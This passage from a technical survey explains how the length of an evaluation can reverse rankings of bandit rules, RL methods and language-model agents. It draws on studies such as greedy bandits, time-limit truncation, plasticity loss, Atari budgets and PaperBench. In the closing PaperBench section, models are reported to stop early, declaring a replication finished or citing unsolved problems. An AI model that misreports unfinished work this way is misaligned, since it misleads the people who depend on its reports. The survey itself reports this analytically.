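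Variety in the cases a policy receives can also replace deliberate exploration. In a contextual bandit, the policy is given some facts before each choice, such as a patient's age and weight, and the best arm depends on them. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two arms the greedy rule's regret grows at the best possible rate under a condition called covariate diversity. This condition requires the facts to vary in every direction, even within the set of cases where the policy's current estimates favour one particular arm. Each arm then keeps receiving varied cases, so the policy can correct its estimates. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for average regret under its own diversity conditions.

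Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 problems of 10,000 steps each, with two arms and three varying facts. The greedy rule had the lowest regret. When they added a constant term to the facts, which breaks the condition, its regret grew linearly. They also tested Greedy-First, which begins greedily and starts exploring only if its data suggest that the greedy estimates are not converging. It never switched when the condition held. Without the condition, it had the lowest regret of all the rules and switched in 69 of the 1,000 problems, or 139 when the competing algorithms had incorrect prior information.

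In one of their tests on medical data, Bastani and colleagues had each rule choose a low, medium or high dose of the blood thinner warfarin for each patient, with every wrong dose counting equally. The high dose was right for very few patients. The greedy rule never prescribed it and still had the lowest regret over the whole dataset, because learning who needed the high dose would have caused more mistakes than ignoring those patients. Bastani and colleagues expected the exploring rules to overtake the greedy rule if there were more patients, and added that the greedy rule would do poorly if mistakes on high-dose patients counted for more.

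In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) identified exactly when the greedy rule avoids linear regret in problems with a finite, known set of possible reward patterns. Almost any reasonable algorithm also avoids it in those cases, so the greedy rule's long-run success depends more on the problem than on the rule.

### Language models as bandit players

Researchers also use bandits to test whether language models explore. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, a 2023 model, chose repeatedly among five buttons. One gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompt stated the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with a basic prompt had a median reward of 0.63, on a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse button and 1 means always choosing the best, compared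 with 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for Thompson sampling. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the same prompt scored well below both.

The GPT-4 figures come from only 10 runs at the shorter length and 20 at the longer, but the problem was already visible in the 100-round runs. In half of them, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds, compared with 1% to 2% of runs for UCB and Thompson sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. More rounds are unlikely to fix it, because a policy that has stopped trying the best button cannot learn that it is best. A different prompt, which encouraged exploration, summarised past results and asked for step-by-step reasoning, had no suffix failures. Its median reward over 100 rounds was only 0.47, so a developer who compared only rewards would have kept the first prompt, which fails in longer runs.

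Training can make a model greedier while improving its score. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits lasting 50 steps and tested them over 300 steps. The model in the last row of the table learned by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward each time it chose the same arm as UCB.

| Policy | Average reward, 50 steps | Average reward, 300 steps | Best arm chosen, 50 steps | Best arm chosen, 300 steps | Best arm never chosen from step 150 on |
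|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 65.4% | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 55.8% | 78.5% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 67.7% | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Model trained to imitate UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 70.7% | 85.7% | 9.4% |

At 50 steps, the greedy rule is well ahead of Thompson sampling in both reward and how often it chooses the best arm. By 300 steps, it chooses the best arm less often than Thompson sampling, and its lead in reward has almost disappeared.

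The trained model beat its teacher at both lengths, but it abandoned the best arm in 6 of 64 runs, compared with the teacher's 3. That difference could be chance, although the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. It usually described a version of UCB in which an arm's bonus depends on how often the arm has been tried and not on the total number of steps. The bonus then doesn't grow while an arm goes untried, so the model may never go back to it. If so, UCB should overtake the model in a long enough run, but it had not done so by 300 steps, six times the training horizon.

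Several other studies use evaluations short enough that early commitment can still look good. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a language-model version of Thompson sampling had lower regret than the classic algorithm over 100 steps when the language model's sampling parameter was 1.2. With the parameter at 1, it acted almost greedily in many trials. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to delegate work to. Across 30 runs, all the models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, often when it was the worse one. UCB mostly chose the better agent.

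*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that people, models and algorithms all had low regret with two arms. With four arms and 300 rounds, people did best. The models' tendency to exploit typically peaked around round 50, while people's stayed fairly steady. Because the four-armed task was longer and more complex, the result does not show how much of the human advantage came from length.

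## Reinforcement learning: policies judged beyond their time limit

Most simulated tasks in reinforcement learning stop after a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than a policy would have to run for in real use. A simulated robot may practise walking in episodes of 300 steps, although walking has no natural end. How the training software records the cut-off at step 300 can affect whether the robot stays upright after that point.

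### Why training episodes have a limit

Time limits make a policy's experience more varied. A robot stuck in a corner learns little from another thousand steps there, whereas a restart puts it somewhere new. When *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) removed timed restarts, most runs learned much more slowly or not at all, and the policies explored poorly.

An episode can therefore end by truncation or by termination, when the task itself ends, for instance because the robot falls. The difference matters because many training algorithms rely on estimates of value, the expected discounted return from a given state onwards. After termination, no reward remains, so the value is 0. Towers and colleagues explain that after truncation, the algorithm should use its own estimate of the final state's value. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of their software library,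 did not clearly separate the two cases. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on training simulated legged robots, noted that popular training software also ignored the difference.

Evaluators can make the same mistake by assuming a robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls this truncation bias, which makes policies look worse than they are.

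### What a false ending does to a policy

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for walking and could walk forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking on is worth 100 at every step. If the software records the cut-off at step 300 as a termination, walking on appears to be worth only 9.6 with ten steps left, and 1 on the last step. Now suppose the robot can also dive forward, which earns 5 but ends in a fall from which it cannot get up. The dive is worth far less than the 100 from walking on, but on step 300 it appears to be the better choice because walking seems to be worth only 1. A policy with access to the step number will therefore learn to walk for 299 steps and then dive.

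Many policies cannot see the step count. The same posture then looks identical at step 20 and at step 300, and the algorithm averages two conflicting lessons. If the cut-off falls on one step in 300, the estimated value $v$ of walking settles where

$$v = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{299}{300}\,v,$$

which gives about 75 instead of 100. A discount factor of 0.987 would have the same effect. With 50-step episodes the value falls to about 34, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.970, and a reward 50 steps away keeps 22% of its weight instead of 61%. False endings thus make a policy more short-sighted than its developer intended, especially when episodes are short.

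### Two kinds of time limit

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two settings that need opposite remedies. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a football match. The policy should then see the remaining time, which they call time-awareness. In other tasks the limit is only a training convenience, and the algorithm should carry on estimating future reward at the cut-off. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping, where bootstrapping means using one value estimate to improve another. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

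$$\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended,}\\ r + \gamma\,v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

One of their small test problems illustrates both remedies. A policy moves around a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carries a penalty of 1, standing still carries none, and an episode lasts three steps unless the policy reaches a reward first. The table gives the value of heading for the larger reward from different distances, ignoring the smaller one. The third column follows from Pardo and colleagues' formula for a policy that does not observe the time and treats each cut-off as an ending.

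| Moves to the larger reward | Real limit, three steps left | Cut-off treated as an ending | No real limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.4 | 40.3 |

The standard treatment is wrong whether or not the time limit is real. If the policy has only three steps, it still sends the policy towards a reward four moves away, when standing still would be better. It also makes a large reward seven moves away look almost worthless when there is no real limit and the policy could reach it.

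On a five-by-five grid, a policy that starts next to the smaller reward is seven moves from the larger one. The standard policy takes the nearby reward and scores 19. A policy trained with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the larger reward and scores −3 in a three-step test but 43 in a test of seven steps or more.

Another of their problems shows how a deadline can justify taking risks. A car is nine places from an exit, behind a queue of traffic. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Assuming the car otherwise stays where it is, always overtaking reaches the exit within 15 steps 34.6% of the time, compared with 30.4% for always waiting. With 16 steps, waiting does better, succeeding 40.2% of the time compared with 34.6% for overtaking. With enough time, waiting almost always succeeds,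 while overtaking never exceeds about 35%. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, a policy that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risk to the time and distance left. Policies without that input learned various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

### The photo finish

Pardo and colleagues observed the dive at the end of an episode when they trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They used 300-step episodes and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. A policy that received the remaining time as an input learned to hop efficiently and then throw the robot forward just before the end, which they describe as a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

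With the rewards from the earlier example, the diving robot scores 304 in a 300-step test and a steady walker scores 300. They tie at 304 steps, and after 1,000 steps the walker leads 1,000 to 304. The diver is ahead only in tests of 300 to 303 steps, but a test at the training limit falls in that range.

That calculation assumes that the policy always dives at step 300. If the policy receives a countdown as input and the evaluator sets it to 1,000, the policy may walk for 999 steps and dive on the last one. The evaluator would then miss the fall at either test length, and would have to run the simulation past the end of the countdown to see it.

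### Running far past the limit

To study tasks without a real time limit, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat standard PPO, even when PPO trained in 1,000-step episodes. One Hopper policy trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. Training in short episodes therefore didn't prevent good performance in long runs, as long as the algorithm handled the cut-off correctly.

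The published scores for these tests measure endurance less well than the million-step limit suggests. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so if a robot earns reward at a steady rate, everything after step 500 contributes less than 1% of its score. Better evidence of endurance is that the robot was still hopping at the end of the test.

A third experiment counted the targets each policy reached, without discounting later ones. A ball had to push a cube to a target, which then jumped to a new random position, so the task never ended. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. Policies trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than those trained with the standard method. Standard training does little to reward a policy for reaching one target in a good position for the next, because the episode usually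 ends before the next one is reached.

Developers can run the simulation past the cut-off to observe what happens next instead of estimating it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of extra steps needed. If rewards never exceed 1 in size and the discount factor is 0.99, another 459 steps are enough to bring the error in the estimated value below 1. Those steps make a 50-step episode about ten times as long, but they lengthen a 10,000-step episode by less than 5%.

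In a long test, the evaluator also has to decide what happens after a fall. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) ran policies for 10,000 steps in simulations that put the robot back on its feet whenever it fell. In most cases, policies trained to maximise reward across these restarts earned more per step than policies trained only up to the next restart, but they needed more restarts. The ranking of the two kinds of policy would therefore depend on whether the test scores total reward or counts falls.

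### Token and turn limits

Developers of language models also limit the length of each answer during training, usually by capping the number of tokens, or word fragments. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. An answer that hit the limit scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. They then tested the model on competition problems with limits up to eight times as long.

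| Token limit in the test | Before training | After training, unfinished answers score 0 | After training, model must answer at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 7.0% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 77.2% |

The ranking reverses between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. A test at the training limit shows a gain of 41 percentage points, while a test at 64,000 tokens shows a loss of 22 points. The reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three small models with two training limits each.

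The trained models wrote short answers even when they had room for long ones, and making them write more did not restore the lost accuracy. When Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the final answer written by a version trained with a 4,000-token limit and told it to continue, up to four times, its score at 64,000 tokens stayed the same.

The results depended heavily on how training scored answers that reached the limit. In the last column, the model had to answer at once when it reached the limit in training, and was marked on that answer. This almost removed the loss at 64,000 tokens, but it also removed the gain at 8,000. When training ignored unfinished answers, the model still lost 19 points at 64,000. None of the methods kept both the full gain at the training limit and the original model's accuracy at longer ones. The loss also depends on the task. On a set of programming problems, the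 model trained at 8,000 tokens scored only 1 point below the original model at the longest limit, with answers less than a quarter as long.

A test much shorter than the training horizon can mislead in the other direction. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that take several turns, such as writing code, running it and correcting it. On one set of programming tasks with a ten-turn limit, reinforcement learning raised the share that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts from 56.8% to 66.5%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 31.5% and the original 42.8%. In experiments with a smaller model, training improved recovery from mistakes but did not make individual actions better on average. This may explain the reversal, because a short test leaves too few turns for recovery.

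Zhu and colleagues then varied the turn limit during training and showed the model how many turns remained. This raised the result at a quarter of the turns to 45.5% and left the full-length result at 66.8%. The other models could also see the remaining turns during the test, so seeing them at test time was not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

### When longer training does not help

Training on longer episodes sometimes makes a policy less short-sighted. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a memory system for game-playing language models on sequences of two or five turns. The five-turn version had a higher total score over extended play, and its lead grew as the games went on.

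A longer training horizon can also damage short-range skills. In goal-reaching tasks, a policy must reach a given target, such as an arrangement of cubes. Developers often train these policies on recordings of past behaviour, treating a later state in each recording as the goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, separated three horizons that normally change together: the distance to the training goals, the distance to the test goals, and the length of the test. A perfect planner split each test task into nearby goals, so every policy faced the same short stages. Policies that imitated the recordings still became much worse as their training goals moved further away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, though how much depended on the method.

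According to Zhou and colleagues, this happens because a distant goal gives little information about the next action. Someone can move three cubes into place in six orders, so the final arrangement does not show which cube to pick up first. The policy learns to respond less to goals, even nearby ones. Replacing some goals with unrelated states also harmed every method they tried, so distance is not the whole explanation. They then trained the long-range policy to react to changes in its surroundings as a short-range policy does, which raised the success rate in their three-cube tasks from 4% to 30%.

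In *Completion vs Optimality*, the bricklayer study, policies usually reached a knee-preservation score of about 0.523 at age 65, whether they were trained on 13 years or 49. A score of 1 means undamaged, and a reference policy calculated by working backwards from the end of the career reached 0.794. At each training length, six to eight of the ten runs settled on the poorer solution, working at maximum effort from the start and slowing down as the damage mounted.

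In the 49-year runs that ended this way, the policy settled within the first 1% of training on maximum effort at the start of the career. The first updates favour hard work because it earns more right away and damage has not yet begun to reduce earnings. Later years of simulated experience did not undo this. A simulated basketball career gave similar results. Policies trained on 7, 10, 15 or 20 seasons scored between 0.614 and 0.648, against 0.764 for the reference policy. Both careers used the same simulation engine, so they are not independent tests.

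These policies chose only how hard to work, because the study had fixed how they divided their time between activities. When they could also choose how to divide their time, they neglected their main activity, and the simulation ended their careers at an average age of 27.8. A variant replaced this ending with a penalty during training and let the simulated career continue. This treated a true ending as one the policy could continue past, which is the opposite of the error with the walking robot. In the test, where careers could still end, they ended even earlier, at 24.7.

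Changing the starting point of training had more effect than changing its length, though the evidence is weak. When the bricklayer policies began training with a preference for low effort, four of ten runs avoided the usual outcome, compared with two of ten before.

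## Reinforcement learning: methods that lead early and fall behind later

Researchers who compare learning methods must decide how much experience to give each one before scoring it. This budget is also an evaluation horizon, because a method keeps changing its policy as it learns. Some methods improve quickly and then level off or get worse, while slower ones keep improving. For Atari video games, the most common test of such methods, the two standard budgets differ by a factor of 500.

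### Networks that stop learning

A neural network has layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training starts from small random weights and uses backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, which is poor performance on old data.

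Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured loss of plasticity with a long series of equally difficult tasks. They trained a network to tell apart two classes of images, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The network went through 1,200 images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. It then started on another pair of classes, keeping all its weights except those of the output layer.

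The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was at best slightly better than a linear network, a much simpler model. The study's preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. With some settings for the size of each weight change, the network did well on the first two tasks but ended up worse than the linear network, so a developer who chose between settings after two tasks could easily have picked a bad one.

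In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to classify images from five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. Up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, because its earlier learning helped. After that it fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, a common technique called normalisation performed better than plain backpropagation at first but worse later.

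### A robot that stops walking

The same study used PPO, the algorithm that produced the diving Hopper, to train a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although the task had not changed. Dohare and colleagues note that researchers typically run these experiments for only 3 million steps. The usual test therefore ends around PPO's peak.

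The collapse combines forgetting with loss of plasticity, because the robot lost a good way of walking and could not relearn it. If the task never changes, a developer can save the policy at its peak and stop training, so the best score so far is a fair measure. Saving a policy helps less when the robot has to keep adapting. In another version of the experiment, the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

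Part of the problem was Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each weight change. Adam keeps one running average of the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, and another of the gradient's square. With the default settings, the second average adjusts much more slowly, so a sudden large gradient can cause a very large weight change. Making both averages adjust at the same speed helped a lot, but performance still declined after the first two changes in friction.

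### Continual backpropagation

As the networks lost plasticity, many of their units stopped responding to any input, their weights grew, and the remaining units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. It scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
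2. At long intervals, it picks the unit with the lowest score in each layer, leaving out units that it replaced recently.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not immediately affect what the rest of the network has learned.

In the 100-class experiment, the method replaced one of a layer's 512 units about once every 200 updates, and the deficit at 100 classes disappeared. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network using the method reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125.

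For the robot, Dohare and colleagues combined the method with a small penalty on large weights, and PPO kept improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone could also prevent the collapse, but only when it was so strong that the robot's walking stayed mediocre.

Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting. It also matters less for systems that stop learning before people use them, such as large language models, whose developers usually freeze the weights before release. Dohare and colleagues expect only small gains from it when a network is trained once and then adapted to a few further tasks.

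### Later findings on causes and remedies

Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes the cause as unknown. Without a known cause, researchers have no direct way to check whether a network has lost plasticity, so they look at whether it learns as well as a new network would.

Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that before a network fails to learn a new task, most of the meaningful curvature in its error surface disappears at the start of that task. Training adjusts the weights by following the slope of this surface, which no longer works once the curvature is gone. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes of plasticity loss from theory and proposes a remedy for one of them, the weakening of the gradient during training. Grieco, D'Elia and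 colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that in PPO the loss of plasticity also depends on how widely the policy spreads its actions around its preferred one. The amount of exploration can therefore affect how well a method learns later, as well as what it discovers.

Remedies for plasticity loss that work in one setting can fail in another. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested existing remedies on methods like PPO, which learn mainly from recent experience. Several failed, and some were worse than doing nothing. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) tested remedies on three simulated control tasks with added noise. The remedies helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the robot's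 observations became noisier. But combining two of them, periodic resets and layer normalisation, was worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. Some of the damage may therefore already occur during a short test, hidden by the method's rapid early progress. In their hardest settings, the main cause of failure was unstable value estimates, so a late decline in performance does not by itself show that a network has lost plasticity.

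### Two hours of Atari or 925

The older of the two Atari benchmarks allows a method 200 million frames to learn each game, which *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) puts at about 925 hours of play. Each action usually lasts four frames, so this is 50 million actions. The newer benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play.

The newer benchmark began with a method that did well on little data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the next frames of a game and then trains on those predictions. It used about 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones. After 100,000 real steps, it beat PPO and Rainbow, a leading method at the time, on nearly all of 26 games. By 500,000 steps, PPO had caught up.

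Kaiser and colleagues also started PPO training from SimPLe's policy. PPO then scored higher early on but finished lower than it did when trained from scratch. They suspect that the policy, built to score well at 100,000 steps, had become too predictable to explore. It would then resemble the greedy bandit rules that settle early on one arm.

SimPLe's lead over Rainbow depended partly on Rainbow's settings. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million steps, ten times the length of the comparison. Other researchers then retuned it for 100,000 steps without changing the algorithm, and it and SimPLe won 13 games each. One retuned version, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), became a standard baseline.

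A learner's score can fall as training continues. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists results in which a learner averaged 75.1 points in the game Breakout after 50 million frames and 35.1 after 200 million. In another game, Alien, the average rose from about 1,427 to 2,742 over the same period.

### The same settings at two budgets

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hyperparameters chosen on a small training budget still work on a large one. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of the network. The study varied 12 of them in two methods, DER and DrQ(ε), across 26 games, in about 108,000 training runs. The larger budget was 10 million actions (40 million frames), a hundred times the smaller one.

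The best settings mostly did not carry over. These are the clearest reversals.

| Setting | After 100,000 actions | After 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions between updates | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Steps of actual reward in each value estimate | About 10 is best | Lower is better, down to 1 for DER |
| Width of the image-processing layers | A quarter of the standard width is worst | A quarter of the standard width is best |
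| Layer normalisation in the later layers | Worse than none | Best option |
| Adam's ε, a small constant in its formula | Best below 0.00015 | Best at 0.015 |

The last reversal surprised Obando-Ceron and colleagues, because ε exists mainly to prevent numerical errors. The table may overstate how common reversals are, since the researchers tried many values on the small budget and then hand-picked the most informative ones to try on the large budget.

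The rankings of settings changed less between methods than between budgets, and the best settings for DER were often also the best for DrQ(ε). The rankings changed most between games. On the larger budget, a discount factor of 0.99 was best for DER in 12 games but worst in *Private Eye*. A crossover in the average over 26 games therefore does not necessarily appear in every game.

Some rankings of whole methods survive a longer run. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) introduced BBF, a method designed for Atari 100k, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, and trained it for a million actions alongside two older methods, SPR and SR-SPR. SR-SPR is SPR with periodic resets of the network, and its advantage over SPR faded by the end, but BBF stayed ahead of both throughout. BBF's settings had not changed, so a method built for a small budget does not have to fall behind as soon as the budget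 grows. However, a million actions is only a fiftieth of the older benchmark's budget.

### Why frequent updates help early and hurt later

Many of these methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per action. DQN, the method that made Atari a popular benchmark, has a ratio of 0.25, so it makes 25,000 updates over 100,000 actions. Over the same number of actions, DER makes 100,000 updates with a ratio of 1, and BBF makes 800,000 with a ratio of 8. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes ratios of 4 or more as common among top-performing systems.

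More updates extract more information from each action, which matters most when actions are scarce. But *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that too many updates make the network overfit to the peculiarities of a small amount of data and lose the plasticity to learn from later data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried 128 and 256 updates per step on simulated control tasks. Agents trained in the ordinary way got almost no reward, while those trained with periodic resets still did reasonably well.

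A reset discards what the network has learned but keeps the stored experience, so the network can relearn from a broader set of data. This suits methods that store a lot of experience. PPO stores very little, and Dohare and colleagues point out that a full reset would make it start learning from scratch.

Even with a large store, performance can drop sharply just after a reset. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023), the performance of a simulated running humanoid fell back to its initial level. A test that ends at that moment underrates the method, just as a bandit test can if it ends right after a doubling-trick restart. The paper's remedy is to train several networks and reset them one at a time.

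More selective repairs have given mixed results. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReDo, which reinitialises inactive units. In the paper's Atari tests at high replay ratios, ReDo beat both resets and a penalty on large weights. In Dohare and colleagues' preliminary test on the ant robot, PPO with ReDo and a weight penalty did worse than PPO with the penalty alone.

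The number of reward steps in each value estimate involves a similar trade-off. A method can estimate a state's value by adding up the next $n$ actual rewards and using its own estimate for the rest. A larger $n$ makes learning faster but leaves a larger error in the long run. After each reset, BBF starts with $n = 10$ and reduces it to 3, much as Bitner's hybrid starts with move-to-front and switches to transpose. Schwarzer and colleagues found that this worked much better than keeping $n$ at 3 or 10.

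### A simple model of the reversal

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, uses a known regret bound to explain why the ranking can depend on the amount of data. Suppose a method describes each situation with $d$ features and estimates values as weighted sums of them. If $I$ measures the error that remains however well it chooses the weights, its worst-case regret after $K$ episodes grows roughly like

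$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K,$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of using an inexact description.

For example, a small model with $d = 16$ and $I = 0.025$ has regret of $16\sqrt{K} + 0.1K$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$ has $100\sqrt{K} + 0.01K$. The small model has less regret after 10,000 episodes (2,600 against 10,100), but the large model has less after 10 million (about 416,000 against 1.05 million). The large model adds less regret with each new episode from about episode 218,000, but its total stays higher until about episode 871,000.

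The choice between total and final scores can also change rankings in practice. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compared methods on ten games over 200 million frames, scoring each by its average over the last 10% of training. Two of the methods, IQN and Rainbow, swapped places when scores were averaged over all of training instead.

Korkmaz concludes that performance with plentiful data carries no relevant information about performance with little data. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, since the theorem concerns worst cases for a simplified kind of learner and shows only that the ranking can reverse. It does not always reverse. BBF, for example, kept its lead through a tenfold increase in data. Larger networks also don't always benefit more from extra data. In Obando-Ceron and colleagues' experiments, the narrowest image-processing layers performed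 worst on the small budget and best on the large one.

### Different budgets for different uses

The two benchmarks can rank methods in opposite orders without either being wrong, because they are useful for different practical decisions. Schwarzer and colleagues give healthcare and robotics as areas where experience is hard to collect. A developer there needs to know what a method can learn from a little data, and may not care which method would perform best after 925 hours. If a fast simulator is available, final performance matters more. Kaiser and colleagues reported results at both lengths for SimPLe, which can be the right choice for 100,000 steps but the wrong one for a million.

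Korkmaz argues that many papers on Atari 100k chose their baseline by mistakenly assuming that the type of method that led at 200 million frames would also be the strongest with little data. Beating that baseline therefore looked more impressive than it was.

Developers may make the same mistake in the other direction, because tuning a method on short runs takes much less computing time. In Obando-Ceron and colleagues' study, a run of 100,000 actions took two to four hours and a run of 40 million frames took one to two days. Moderately longer runs can still be practical. Schwarzer and colleagues' million-action runs, with two updates per action, needed only 2.5 times as much computation as running BBF for 100,000 actions with eight updates per action.

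## Research and engineering agents under different time budgets

The Atari budgets limit how long a method can train. For a language model that has finished training, the budget instead limits how long it can work on one task. The model runs inside a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and decides when the run ends. The policy being tested is the agent, meaning the model and harness together, so changing the harness can alter a ranking as much as changing the time limit.

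### Machine-learning PhDs against o1

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison of agents and people over many hours of work. Agents were asked to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. For each paper, an agent had to write the programs, run the experiments and leave a script that would reproduce the results on a fresh machine. A language model then marked the work against a checklist that one of the original paper's authors had helped to write. The score was the share of checklist items the work satisfied, weighted by importance.

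Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning, or were studying for one, as a human baseline. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, worked on the same papers for 36 hours, and the researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. At first o1 was ahead, perhaps because the people were still reading, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the people reached 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The researchers note that the same pattern had appeared in an earlier benchmark, RE-Bench.

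The crossover point is approximate. The human curve shows the best of three attempts, while o1's shows the average of three runs. The people could also use AI assistants, and their clock stopped between working sessions unless an experiment was running. These differences favour the people, so a typical PhD student working without help would probably have overtaken o1 later, if at all.

Because o1's score changed so little with more time, Starace and colleagues suggested that runs on a cheaper version of the benchmark could be much shorter. A one-hour test would have given o1 about the same score but put it ahead of the human participants.

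### The same limit, opposite rankings

In the main experiment, which used all 20 papers and a 12-hour limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. Agents could end their runs at any time, and every model except Claude often stopped early, declaring the replication finished or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. When the researchers tried a harness that did not let agents stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

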